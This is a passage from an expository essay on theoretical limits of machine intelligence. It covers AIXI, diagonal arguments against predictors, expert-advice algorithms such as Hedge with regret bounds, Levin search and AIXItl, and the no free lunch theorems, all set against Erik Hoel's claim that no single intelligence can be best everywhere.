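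The Legg–Hutter score is less strict, because it measures only the reward an agent can expect from the start. AIXI's total expected reward is finite, so all but a tiny part of it comes within some finite number of steps, and a table can store what AIXI does in those steps. For any margin, however small, some program therefore scores within that margin of AIXI, but no program reaches AIXI's score. So there is no highest-scoring computable agent, just as there is no largest number below 1.

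AIXI's incomputability rules out building the best possible agent, but not a very good one, though it doesn't show engineers how to build one. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

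### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The proof that AIXI is incomputable relies on an environment that runs the agent's program and rewards any action other than the one the program chooses. A similar method, called a diagonal argument, defeats every computable predictor, meaning any program that guesses the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits before it.

One simple predictor guesses whichever bit has come up more often, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, we make each bit the opposite of its guess:

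| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence is 1 0 1 0 1 and so on forever. The predictor gets every bit wrong, although a program that alternates, starting with 1, would predict them all. The same construction works for any computable predictor, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess. The resulting sequence is therefore computable, and another predictor that contains this program never makes a mistake on it.

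The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963. He added that once we have found a sequence that a machine can't learn, we can build another machine that learns both that sequence and everything the first machine could learn. He concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine" (quoted in Belot (2020), *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*).

For example, we can improve the majority predictor by having it assume alternation, starting with 1, until that fails, and then go back to counting. The new predictor learns 1 0 1 0 as well as every sequence the old one did. But it fails on another sequence, which begins 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0. We could add that sequence too, but the next predictor would fail on yet another.

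Only an uncomputable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. Ray Solomonoff's method, on which AIXI's first three steps are based, does this by weighing all programs. No program can run the method, so no program can generate a sequence that always proves it wrong by flipping its guesses.

### The price of a stronger predictor

Putnam's argument leaves open whether some short, elegant program could learn nearly everything. Legg answered this question in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor is right from some point on, and he allows the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

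Some simple predictors learn very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all zeros, however complicated the beginning. But every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself, because a program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and flipping its guesses. Legg concludes that a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be n bits long, give or take a constant.

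A predictor of roughly that length is also enough. Legg's construction stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, waits until that many have produced enough bits, and uses one that matches the sequence so far to predict the next bit. Without the stored number, it might wait forever for a program that has stalled.

This limit leaves a lot of room for improvement. A predictor only slightly larger than a terabyte (8 trillion bits) could learn every sequence that any terabyte-long program can produce. It would be hopelessly slow, and there is no general method for finding the number it needs to store. These are serious obstacles to building this particular predictor, but they don't show that predictors in general run out of improvements early.

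Randomness doesn't help much either. If a predictor's guesses are partly random, a sequence can always be built from the bits it is less likely to guess, and the predictor will do no better than chance. Measuring complexity by running time instead of program length doesn't help either, because flipping a bit adds almost no time. Legg also shows that, for predictors above a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about them. This is a problem for anyone who wants a proof that a predictor is powerful, but engineers can still train one and test it.

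### How common the failures are

The diagonal argument shows that every computable predictor fails on at least one computable sequence. Belot goes further and argues that failures vastly outnumber successes.

If we allow all infinite sequences, including those that no program produces, each predictor fails on more sequences than it learns. It learns a countable infinity of them, as many as there are whole numbers, and fails on an uncountable infinity, which is larger. Among computable sequences, the successes and failures are equally numerous in this sense, so Belot uses a different standard of size, which can be explained as a game. Two players take turns adding bits to a sequence. The first wants the predictor to learn the finished sequence, and the second wants it to fail. The second player can always win by adding, on each turn, a bit that the predictor gets wrong. A program can play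 this strategy, and for Belot this makes the sequences that the predictor learns "incomparably less common" than the rest. The result still holds if a predictor counts as learning a sequence even when it makes mistakes forever, provided their share of all its guesses shrinks to zero.

But every predictor does equally badly by this standard. Belot describes an "evil twin" that always guesses the opposite of the original predictor and so learns none of the same sequences. The sequences the twin does learn are just as rare, in Belot's sense, as those the original learns. The standard therefore doesn't distinguish a good scientist from someone who bets against every pattern the scientist finds, so it is of little use for measuring intelligence.

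The result is almost the opposite under the universal prior. The weights add up to at most 1, so the sequences with very long programs together have almost no weight. If n is large enough, Legg's predictor learns sequences that carry nearly all the weight, even though it fails on nearly all sequences by Belot's standard. Whether those failures matter depends on how much weight each sequence deserves.

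### What diagonal arguments imply for superintelligence

As with dominance, this limit applies to people as well as machines. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, as most researchers assume (Roger Penrose is a well-known exception), then for every person there is a computable sequence on which their guesses are no better than coin flips. So the argument can't show that machines will stop near the human level, because it applies at every level.

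Putnam's proof rules out a perfect predictor, but its second step also counts against a limit on prediction at the human level. If a person's predictions are computable, then some program learns every sequence that the person can learn and at least one more. This is weak evidence for machines that are much smarter than us, because the advantage may be as small as one extra sequence.

AIXI also loses to other agents in some environments. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) describes one that gives AIXI a reward of 0 at each of the first n steps and gives another agent a reward of 1. Like the buddy environments, this one is computable even though AIXI is not, because it only needs a finite table of what AIXI would do in those steps. Even so, the other agent's Legg–Hutter score can exceed AIXI's only if we switch to a different reference machine.

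On the original machine, an environment with a bigger table usually has a smaller weight. If recording AIXI's actions takes one bit per step, a table for 100 steps brings the environment's weight below 10^−30, so AIXI can do much worse than another agent there with little effect on its average.

Diagonal failures matter more when an agent has an opponent. The sequence that defeats a predictor is very unlikely to arise by accident, because producing it requires running the predictor or knowing in advance what it will guess. A rival with a copy of the program could run it to produce that sequence. For example, a machine that plays rock-paper-scissors by a fixed rule will lose every round to anyone who has its code, however well it plays against strangers. It can protect itself by choosing at random, which gives it an even chance in each round that isn't a draw. A superintelligence would face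 the same limit against an opponent that could run a copy of it. The weakness is narrow, because an opponent can exploit it only with a copy or some other way to predict the system.

### AIXI as an upper limit

Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. On the scale of Legg–Hutter scores, they place human-level AI partway up, superintelligence well above it, and AIXI at the top. They define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of human experts. They argue that forecasts extrapolated from today's systems may go wrong if superintelligence turns out to be very different. A theoretical limit still puts an upper bound on what is possible. For example, it limits how quickly any system can learn from data, because Solomonoff's method makes the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable environments.

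AIXI starts with no data, so they say it should be compared with a method of training a model. Comparing it with a finished model would be unfair unless AIXI had seen the same data. Even in a fair comparison, a specialized method may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but they say AIXI is certain to overtake it once the tests are broad enough. The example with the bell followed the same pattern, since the best agent on average lost in one environment.

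Genewein and colleagues also list problems with the ideal. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so it can't represent a world that contains AIXI or reason properly about itself or another agent of its kind. They cite a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this. They also acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can approximate Solomonoff's method, and that adding planning would bring it closer to AIXI, but they say their arguments for this route to superintelligence are neither complete nor conclusive.

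Nobody knows how far below the maximum score humans are, which makes the maximum less informative. The score depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so there is no general way to compute it exactly, and Legg and Hutter leave the human score open. Kelly's question of why we could not already be near the maximum therefore has no numerical answer on this scale. Legg and Hutter do give a reason to doubt that we are. Much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from our own senses, so people may do poorly in the many environments that look nothing like ours, and some learning algorithms may already score comparably to humans.

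## What can be built to match a fixed set of agents

Hoel compares his superorganism only with existing species, and the agents that exist today, whether human, animal or machine, also form a finite list. No one can build a system that exactly matches all of them in every computable environment, but a tiny shortfall would hardly matter. People can build a system that, in many environments, comes very close to the performance of whichever listed agent does best there.

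### Learning whom to follow

Computer scientists call this problem "prediction with expert advice". An expert is any agent, however foolish, whose recommendations the system can see. In each round the experts recommend something, the system chooses, and then everyone learns the outcome. The system doesn't know in advance which experts are good.

The weighted majority algorithm starts every expert with a weight of 1, chooses the prediction with more total weight, and lowers the weight of each expert that was wrong. In this example, three forecasters predict rain or dry weather, and each error halves a forecaster's weight (shown in brackets).

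| Day | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Weighted vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain (1) | rain (1) | dry (1) | rain, 2 to 1 | dry |
| 2 | rain (0.5) | dry (0.5) | dry (1) | dry, 1.5 to 0.5 | dry |
| 3 | rain (0.25) | rain (0.5) | dry (1) | dry, 1 to 0.75 | dry |

By the third day, the one reliable forecaster outvotes the other two.

Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, proves that a system that follows the weighted majority of its experts can't fall far behind the best one. Whenever the system makes a mistake, experts holding at least half the total weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. If ten experts each start with a weight of 1, the total after M mistakes is at most 10 × 0.75^M. An expert that has made 20 mistakes still has a weight of 0.5^20, about a millionth, and the total can't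 be smaller than that, so the system has made at most 56 mistakes.

A gentler penalty brings the system closer to twice the best expert's mistakes, but no deterministic system can guarantee fewer than twice as many. Hazan shows this with two experts, one who always says A and one who always says B. An opponent who can predict the system can make it wrong in all of 100 rounds by always choosing the answer it doesn't predict, as in Putnam's diagonal argument. In each round, one of the two experts is right, so the better one makes at most 50 mistakes.

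The system can remove the factor of two by choosing which expert to follow at random, with probability proportional to each expert's weight. An opponent who knows the weights then still can't tell which expert the system will follow. Hedge, a version of this algorithm, also handles losses between 0 and 1 by shrinking an expert's weight more after a larger loss.

### The regret bound

Regret is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. For T rounds and N experts, with losses between 0 and 1, Hedge guarantees that

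expected regret ≤ √((T ln N) / 2)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result comes from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it along with the rate at which the weights should shrink. For ten experts over 10,000 rounds, a loss of 1 should cut an expert's weight by about 4%.

| Experts | Rounds | Total regret at most | Regret per round |
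|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 107 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 263 | 0.026 |
| 8 billion | 10,000 | 338 | 0.034 |

The last row would cover every living person. Regret grows slowly with the number of experts, N, because it depends on the logarithm of N, but the system still has to collect every expert's advice. If a better agent appears later, a new system can include it with almost no increase in regret.

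The shrinking rate in this version depends on the number of rounds, which the system may not know in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for a version that adjusts the rate as it goes. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the limit rises from 107 to 152.

The bound assumes no distribution over environments, so it doesn't need disputable weights like those in the Legg–Hutter score. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) describes its analysis of such methods as worst-case, with no assumptions about how the sequence arises. The limit of 107 holds for weather records, stock prices, and sequences that an enemy designed to cause trouble.

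But the guarantee is only relative. If all ten experts are hopeless, a system that matches the best of them may be hopeless too.

According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can improve on the rate at which this worst-case regret grows with T and N, because some experts can get ahead by luck. If the outcomes are coin flips and ten experts guess at random for 10,000 rounds, the luckiest will typically get about 77 more right than the expected 5,000. No system can expect to get more than 5,000 right, so even the best possible system will have a regret of about 77. The luckiest expert's lead, like that of "always left" in the two-door example, is not evidence of intelligence.

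A system can even beat all of its experts if it can tell different kinds of problem apart. Suppose half of 10,000 problems are about Go and half are about poker. One expert gets every Go problem right and has even odds on each poker problem, and the other does the reverse. Each makes about 2,500 mistakes. A system that weights the experts separately for Go and poker would make at most 42 mistakes on each kind on average, or about 83 in all. A system that combined two of Hoel's specialists in this way would do better overall than either.

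### When actions change the environment

Using Hedge requires knowing, after each round, how well every expert would have done. A weather forecaster can know this because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo contrast a driver choosing a route to work with an airline setting its prices. The driver has almost no effect on tomorrow's traffic, but the airline's prices can change what its competitors charge next month, so it never finds out what would have happened if it had charged something else.

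Part of the difficulty is missing information. If a system sees only the loss of the expert it followed, it must try the others too, and its worst-case regret then grows with the square root of N instead of the square root of log N. This is manageable with ten experts, but there would be no time to try eight billion.

Regret itself can also be misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

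| Strategy over 100 rounds | Points earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 |

The regret of 200 is the extra reward from defecting in every round if the opponent had kept cooperating, which it would not have done. Hedge compares the experts in the same way, one round at a time, so it learns to defect and ends up with about a third of the points it could have had. Its regret bound still holds, but the bound doesn't count the reward Hedge loses because the opponent responds to its defections.

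De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, solve this by following an expert for many rounds in a row:

1. At the start of each phase, the algorithm usually picks the expert with the best average reward so far. Occasionally it picks one at random, and it does so less often as time goes on.
2. It follows that expert for the whole phase. The first phase with a given expert lasts one round, the second lasts two, and so on.
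3. It updates the expert's average, using only the rewards it actually received.

Longer phases give the opponent time to react. In a single round against tit for tat, cooperating after a defection earns 0 points, while defecting after cooperation earns 5. Over 100 rounds, cooperating earns 297 points and defecting only 104. So the right expert, the one that cooperates, scores higher only when the phases are long enough.

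De Farias and Megiddo prove that, whatever the opponent does, this algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as what any expert earned on average during the phases when the algorithm was following it. The guarantee is weak if an early mistake leaves every expert unable to earn anything in later phases, because the experts are then easy to match.

The stronger result is that, in the long run, the algorithm does as well as the best expert would have done in charge from the start. This requires the opponent to be "flexible", which means an expert's average reward settles to the same value whatever happened before the expert took over. Tit for tat is flexible because it remembers only one round, and so are many other opponents with limited memory.

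Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. In one of their examples, the opponent plays at random for a fixed number of rounds and checks whether the player's moves match a secret sequence. If they match, it lets the player win every later round; otherwise it keeps playing at random forever. If one of ten experts happens to play the secret sequence, a system that doesn't know which one has only a one-in-ten chance of following that expert from the start, and it can't recover from a wrong choice. In their later paper, de Farias and Megiddo relax the flexibility condition by valuing an expert at what it can secure from any point on, whatever has happened before.

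### Every program as an expert

The list of experts can be infinite. In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, Poland and Hutter (2005) use every possible program as an expert and give shorter programs more initial weight. The algorithm uses only finitely many programs at any time and adds new ones later. Some programs would run forever, so the algorithm limits how long each one can run, and this limit can grow over time. Unlike AIXI, the algorithm can run on a computer.

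In the long run, the agent's average reward is at least as high as that of any program that respects the time limits, measured on the history that actually occurred. Poland and Hutter also prove that the agent approaches the best possible average reward in a Markov decision process if some program can always bring the environment onto an ideal course within a fixed number of steps.

Without that condition, the algorithm can fail badly. They describe a version of heaven and hell in which an agent that falls into hell at step t can get out by praying for t steps in a row. Because escape takes longer the later the agent falls in, and the algorithm keeps trying other experts, it almost surely ends up in hell for good. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* makes the related point that the system needs information about how an expert who always chose well would do in the system's own situation,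 which the expert's record of no losses doesn't provide.

Even where the guarantee holds, it has little practical use. The average shortfall shrinks so slowly that, under the basic version of the bound, cutting it to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many for Hedge. The bound also includes a fixed term that depends on the length of the expert's program. In Poland and Hutter's example of a good strategy with a program of only 500 bits, this term has more than 3,300 digits. They don't expect the algorithm to do much better in practice than the bound, because it spends so much time checking experts already known to be bad. After 10,000 phases, it still explores in one phase out of ten.

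Poland and Hutter also tested the algorithm in a game they illustrate with two coauthors who each hope the other will write the paper. Against an opponent that gives in after a fixed number of refusals, the algorithm learned to hold out, however stubborn the opponent was. AIXI (presumably in some simplified form) did not learn to hold out against a stubborn opponent. But when the two played each other, AIXI learned faster and the algorithm gave in. After seeing this, Poland and Hutter doubted that any balance between exploring and exploiting is best everywhere. These experiments modestly support Hoel, though they used small games and concern only one kind of trade-off.

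### Searching for the fastest program

For problems with a definite answer, a system can search for a good program itself instead of relying on experts. Leonid Levin published a method for this in 1973. It works when answers are easy to check, as in factoring. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication.

Levin search runs all programs in parallel and checks their outputs, so nobody has to know in advance which program will find the answer. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time. If finding and checking the answer takes that program t steps, Levin search finishes within about 2^l × t steps. Hoel's list of feats includes factoring immense numbers. Levin search is already as fast at this as the best factoring program anyone will ever write, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the numbers.

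That factor is about a thousand for a 10-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit program, though 100 bits can store only a dozen letters of text. Even if a 100-bit program could solve the problem in a billionth of a second, Levin search might need 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor to 5. His algorithm starts with any exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and divides its time among three tasks:

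1. It spends 10% of the time going through all possible proofs, looking for ones that show that some program always gives the right answer and that its running time stays within some limit.
2. It spends another 10% calculating these limits for the case at hand, to see which program promises to finish soonest.
3. It spends the other 80% running the most promising program, first for one step, then from the beginning for two, then four, and so on until an answer appears.

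The last run takes at most twice the promised time, and the earlier runs together take about as long as the last one, so all the runs take at most about four times the promised time. Because they get only 80% of the computer, the total is at most about five times the promised time.

Finding the proof takes additional time, which is enormous but doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If the proof takes 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the search may take more than 10^300 steps. Calculating the time limits also takes time. In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) describes a simpler variant and claims that its running time grows only with the square of the proof's length. That would be a remarkable improvement, because the time needed to search blindly through all proofs up to a given length grows exponentially with that length.

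Hutter's algorithm can match only programs that come with proofs, and this restriction is essential. A theorem by Manuel Blum shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a faster one. If every program counts, there is no upper envelope for speed on such problems. Hutter says his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, and coming up with a funny story, another item on Hoel's list, seems to be one of them.

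### AIXItl

AIXItl applies a similar search to agents. Its user chooses a maximum program length l, a maximum number of steps t that each program may take per action, and a maximum length for proofs. Each candidate program has to recommend an action and also state how much future reward it expects to earn, averaged over environments with AIXI's weights. A program that could boast would always win, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never overstate this figure. It then works as follows:

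1. Before its first action, it checks every possible proof up to the maximum length and keeps the programs that pass.
2. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs on everything that has happened so far. A program that takes too long counts as promising nothing.
3. It takes the action recommended by the program that promises the most.

Hutter proves that AIXItl can always guarantee at least as much reward as any agent within the limits that comes with a proof of how well it will do. This guarantee is limited because an agent might perform brilliantly without such a proof, and AIXItl would exclude it. The guaranteed rewards are also only averages over environments. Switching between programs can cause problems too, just as it is hard to take over another player's chess game halfway through.

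Each cycle of AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, and checking the proofs beforehand usually takes even longer. Hutter points out that if some program can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can too, though its running time is greater by a very large constant factor. For an AI model made of a billion 16-bit numbers, which is small by current standards, the factor 2^l would have nearly five billion digits.

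Marcus Hutter would have preferred an agent that takes at most t steps per action and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with the same limit, but he thought such an agent might not exist. AIXItl avoids this problem by using far more time than the agents it is compared with.

### What a match costs

A system can match every agent in a limited class if it has more resources than they do, but how much more it needs varies enormously. Combining ten weather models takes ten times as much computation as running one, plus trivial arithmetic. Finding an unknown 100-bit program by Levin search can take 10^30 times as long as running it. Matching even a small modern AI model with AIXItl is physically impossible.

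Hedge needs far less computation than universal search, mainly because it starts with a list of experts that somebody has already found, while universal search has to go through every possible string of bits, nearly all of which are useless. Hoel's comparison class consists of agents that evolution and human engineers have already found, so the computation needed to match them should be much closer to Hedge's, at least for programs that a system can copy and run. Animals such as orcas are harder to consult because a system can't copy and run them.

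Hoel could reply that even needing ten times the computation matters, because specialists that need less will outcompete the combined system. This is a fair point in environments where using computing time or energy reduces the agent's reward. But the system doesn't always have to run every expert. If it can recognize a Go problem, it can run only the Go program, much as a language model can call a calculator when it needs one.

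## The no free lunch theorems

Hoel's second premise is that adapting a system to one set of conditions handicaps it in others. The no free lunch theorems are the closest thing to a proof of this premise. Hoel accepts the theorems, but his argument doesn't depend on them. Others use them to argue that general AI is impossible.

### The theorem for search

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) study search problems with a list of options, each of which has a value. The options might be delivery routes, and the values might be their lengths. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing which option to check next, based on all the options checked so far and their values.

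They proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible way of assigning values to options. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. There are finitely many options and finitely many possible values. This is always true on a digital computer.
2. Every assignment of values counts equally in the average.
3. Only looks at new options count. Going back to an old one costs nothing and gains nothing.
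4. Performance depends only on the values found, so computing time doesn't matter.

The result holds for any measure of performance that meets the fourth assumption, such as the best value found in ten looks or the number of looks needed to find a good one.

### Three boxes

An example with three boxes, A, B and C, shows why. Each box contains either a prize (1) or nothing (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. Two searchers each want to find a prize, and the table shows how many boxes each has to open.

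| Contents of A, B, C | Opening A, then B, then C | Opening C, then B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | never | never |
| 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

The searchers do well on different arrangements, but their overall results are the same. Each finds a prize on the first look in four arrangements, on the second in two, and on the third in one, and finds none in the remaining one. The other four search orders give the same counts, and a searcher that picks boxes at random does equally well on average.

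If the searcher opens A and finds nothing, four arrangements remain. B has a prize in two of them, and so does C, so the searcher can open either next with the same chance of success. It learns nothing about the unopened boxes from those it has opened. Wolpert and Macready's proof repeats this step for each new look, with any number of options and values.

Search can still be easy when the theorem applies. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a formula for the average number of looks needed to find a good enough option when all algorithms tie. With N options, of which n are good enough, it is (N + 1)/(n + 1). If 10,000 out of a million options are good enough, every algorithm needs about 100 looks on average, so a clever algorithm does no better than one that picks at random.

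### Removing some of the arrangements

Now suppose that whenever a box has a prize, so does every box to its right. Only four arrangements are left: 000, 001, 011 and 111. The searcher that starts with C finds a prize at the first look whenever there is one, while the searcher that starts with A needs three looks for 001, two for 011 and one for 111. Starting with C is at least as good in every arrangement and better in two, so it dominates starting with A.

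The searcher that starts with C loses this advantage only if the four arrangements we removed can come up. Across those four, it needs eight looks in total, while its rival needs five.

Ruling out arrangements does not always help us choose between boxes. If we know instead that exactly one box has a prize, only 001, 010 and 100 remain of the eight arrangements. Every order finds the prize in one look in one arrangement, two in another and three in the last, so we still have no reason to prefer any box.

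The difference is that the one-prize set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any arrangement in the set gives another arrangement in the set. The other set is not closed, because shuffling 001 can give 010, which isn't in it. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that if the arrangements in a set count equally, all search algorithms tie on the set if and only if it is closed under permutation.

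Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the sets that meet this condition. With three boxes, a closed set must include either all or none of the arrangements with a given number of prizes, so only 15 of the 255 possible sets are closed. Their formula gives 31 out of 65,535 for four boxes and 511 out of about 10^77 for eight.

These numbers are less conclusive than they look, because the sets of problems people face aren't chosen at random from all possible sets. Igel and Toussaint recognize that the few closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice, but they give a separate reason to doubt this. In most real problems, some options are close to each other, and values can differ only so much between neighbours. On a temperature map, for example, the hottest village is rarely next to the coldest. Shuffling the temperatures could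 put them side by side, so a set of realistic maps isn't closed under permutation.

When a set isn't closed under shuffling, some algorithm does better than another by some measure, but the advantage may be tiny. Igel and Toussaint say only that a "Free Appetizer" is possible. They also extend the condition to arrangements with unequal weights. In that case, all algorithms tie only if shuffled versions of the same arrangement have equal weight.

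### What the theorem leaves out

A searcher that keeps opening box A finds a prize in only four of the eight arrangements, while any searcher that opens all three boxes finds one in seven of the eight. The theorem counts only looks at new options, so it doesn't cover the first searcher. Many practical algorithms don't record which options they have tried, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem's condition fails for algorithms that revisit options. So some algorithms are worse than others even when we average over all possible problems.

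The theorem also treats two algorithms as equal if they open the same boxes in the same order, even if one takes a second to choose and the other a century. It assumes that a searcher can learn about an option only by trying it. Wolpert and Macready exclude the method branch and bound, which can reject a partly planned delivery route if that part is already longer than the best complete route found so far. Playing Go and factoring large numbers, two of the feats on Hoel's list, also have exact rules that a program can use to reason about moves or factors it hasn't tried.

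### The theorem for learning

Wolpert had published a similar theorem for supervised learning in 1996. A learner is given examples with the right answers and has to predict the answers for new cases. If every possible assignment of answers is weighted equally, and the way of scoring errors meets certain conditions, all learners have the same average error on the new cases.

If a learner knows that boxes A and B both contain prizes and has to predict whether C does, the possible arrangements are 110 and 111. A learner that expects the pattern to continue is right in 111, and one that expects it to break is right in 110.

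The claim that no learner is better than any other seems to conflict with statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that gives guarantees for learning algorithms. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* that the standard theory gives these guarantees without assuming which probability distribution the data come from.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) answers that the guarantees and the theorem concern different quantities. The guarantees usually include errors on cases the learner has already seen, while the theorem excludes those errors. The guarantees also often take the true rule as fixed and average over the data it might produce. A scientist instead has one set of data and doesn't know the true rule. Wolpert argues that the scientist can't use such a guarantee to choose a learner without some assumption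 about which rules are likely.

### Wolpert's interpretation

The theorems give all problems equal weight. Wolpert says this is a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms, not a recommendation to treat all problems as equally likely. He and Macready had already written in 1997 that the problems people face in practice certainly don't have equal weights.

He puts more emphasis on a formula that holds for any weighting of the problems. An algorithm's average performance is the sum, over all problems, of each problem's probability times the algorithm's performance on it. The Legg–Hutter score has the same form. An algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the world, meaning it performs best on the problems that come up most.

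A searcher has to know what structure the world has, not just that it has some. If prizes tend to be on the right, the best box to start with is C, but if they tend to be on the left, it is A. Someone who knows only that there is a pattern has no reason to prefer either. Wolpert proves more generally that all search algorithms tie again when we average over every possible set of probabilities.

Wolpert's most striking example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, tests each algorithm on it, and uses the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation uses the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two methods perform equally well. For the same reason, a professor whose algorithms have always beaten a colleague's might start losing tomorrow.

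Wolpert grants that it is hard to construct problems on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that almost no scientist would choose it. He concludes that scientists rely on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state precisely. This is a version of David Hume's problem of justifying predictions from past experience, and it applies to people as much as to machines. If the problem doesn't prevent physicists from making good predictions, it's hard to see why it should prevent a superintelligence from making better ones.

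### How the theorem differs from Hoel's principle

In the essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel takes the theorem to mean that no single model works best in all circumstances. This is correct, but the theorem also implies that, under its assumptions, no method is better than random search. Applied literally to animals, it would mean that an orca hunts no better, on average over all possible worlds, than an animal that moves at random. Hoel's principle is about trade-offs between useful abilities, whereas the theorem doesn't distinguish useful problems from any others.

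The theorem also doesn't show that getting better at one useful task makes a system worse at another, because the losses can all fall on problems that nobody cares about. If each option is a string of 20 bits and each value is 0 or 1, it takes about a million bits to list all the values. Fewer than one in 500 of the possible lists have a description that is even 10 bits shorter. Nearly all the problems in the average are therefore almost patternless, and a system could improve at Go, poker and factoring while getting worse only at problems like these.

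Equal averages also don't mean that each algorithm wins equally often. Suppose one of 100 boxes contains a prize. One searcher opens them in order from 1 to 100, and another starts at box 2 and leaves box 1 until last. The second searcher finds the prize one look sooner in 99 of the 100 cases and 99 looks later in the remaining case. Both take the same number of looks on average, as the theorem requires. Wolpert and Macready discuss such lopsided comparisons and say that little is known about how common they are. The theorem is therefore compatible with a machine that beats us on nearly every problem, even if all problems are weighted equally.

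Hoel expects his principle to apply more as likelihood spreads over more diverse environments. This is partly right, because all algorithms would tie if the spread were even enough. But spreading likelihood equally over a set of environments doesn't produce a tie unless the set is closed under permutation. The four arrangements with prizes on the right were equally likely, and starting with box C was still best.

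He also expects the principle to apply more in environments that change a lot, but change is a problem for an agent only to the extent that the agent can't predict it. Wolpert and Macready have a second theorem for problems that change during the search. All algorithms again tie after the first look, but only when we average over every possible way the problem could change, including completely erratic ones. In one of their examples, all the values move one place along at each step, so a searcher that moves with them sees the same value every time. A predator can follow a migrating herd in a similar way.

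### Lizards and sledgehammers

The reader who compared humans with lizards in a comment on Hoel's essay added that speed also has an upper limit, the speed of light, yet machines can still be very fast by human standards. Hoel thought that some generalized form of the theorem that includes feedback effects is probably why intelligence has no highest peak.

The original theorem doesn't support this picture of hills without a highest peak. When all problems count equally, every algorithm has the same average performance, so there are no hills. When problems have unequal but fixed weights, there is a highest peak, because a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic algorithms and at least one of them must have the best average. Choosing at random between algorithms can't improve on it. Hoel's picture requires weights that keep changing, which the theorem doesn't include. Changing weights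 are a reasonable description of evolution, in which organisms adapt to one another.

Hoel also compared his critics to someone trying to make a single tool that can do everything by strapping more and more tools together, starting with a corkscrew and a sledgehammer. He thought the idea was clearly wrong, and no better in software, though the reason was subtle. A reader answered that strapped-together tools become heavy and expensive, whereas a computer can write a chess program when it needs one. Similarly, a key-copying machine can copy any of a huge number of keys without containing a separate machine for each.

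The sledgehammer's actual problem seems to be its weight, as the reader suggests. For a program, the equivalent is the memory and computing time it needs, and the theorem accounts for neither. So even if Hoel is right about the universal tool, he needs a different argument to show it.

### Free lunches in coevolution

The theorems have exceptions even when all problems count equally. Wolpert mentions one from his 2005 work with Macready on coevolution, where a candidate's quality depends on how well it does against opponents.

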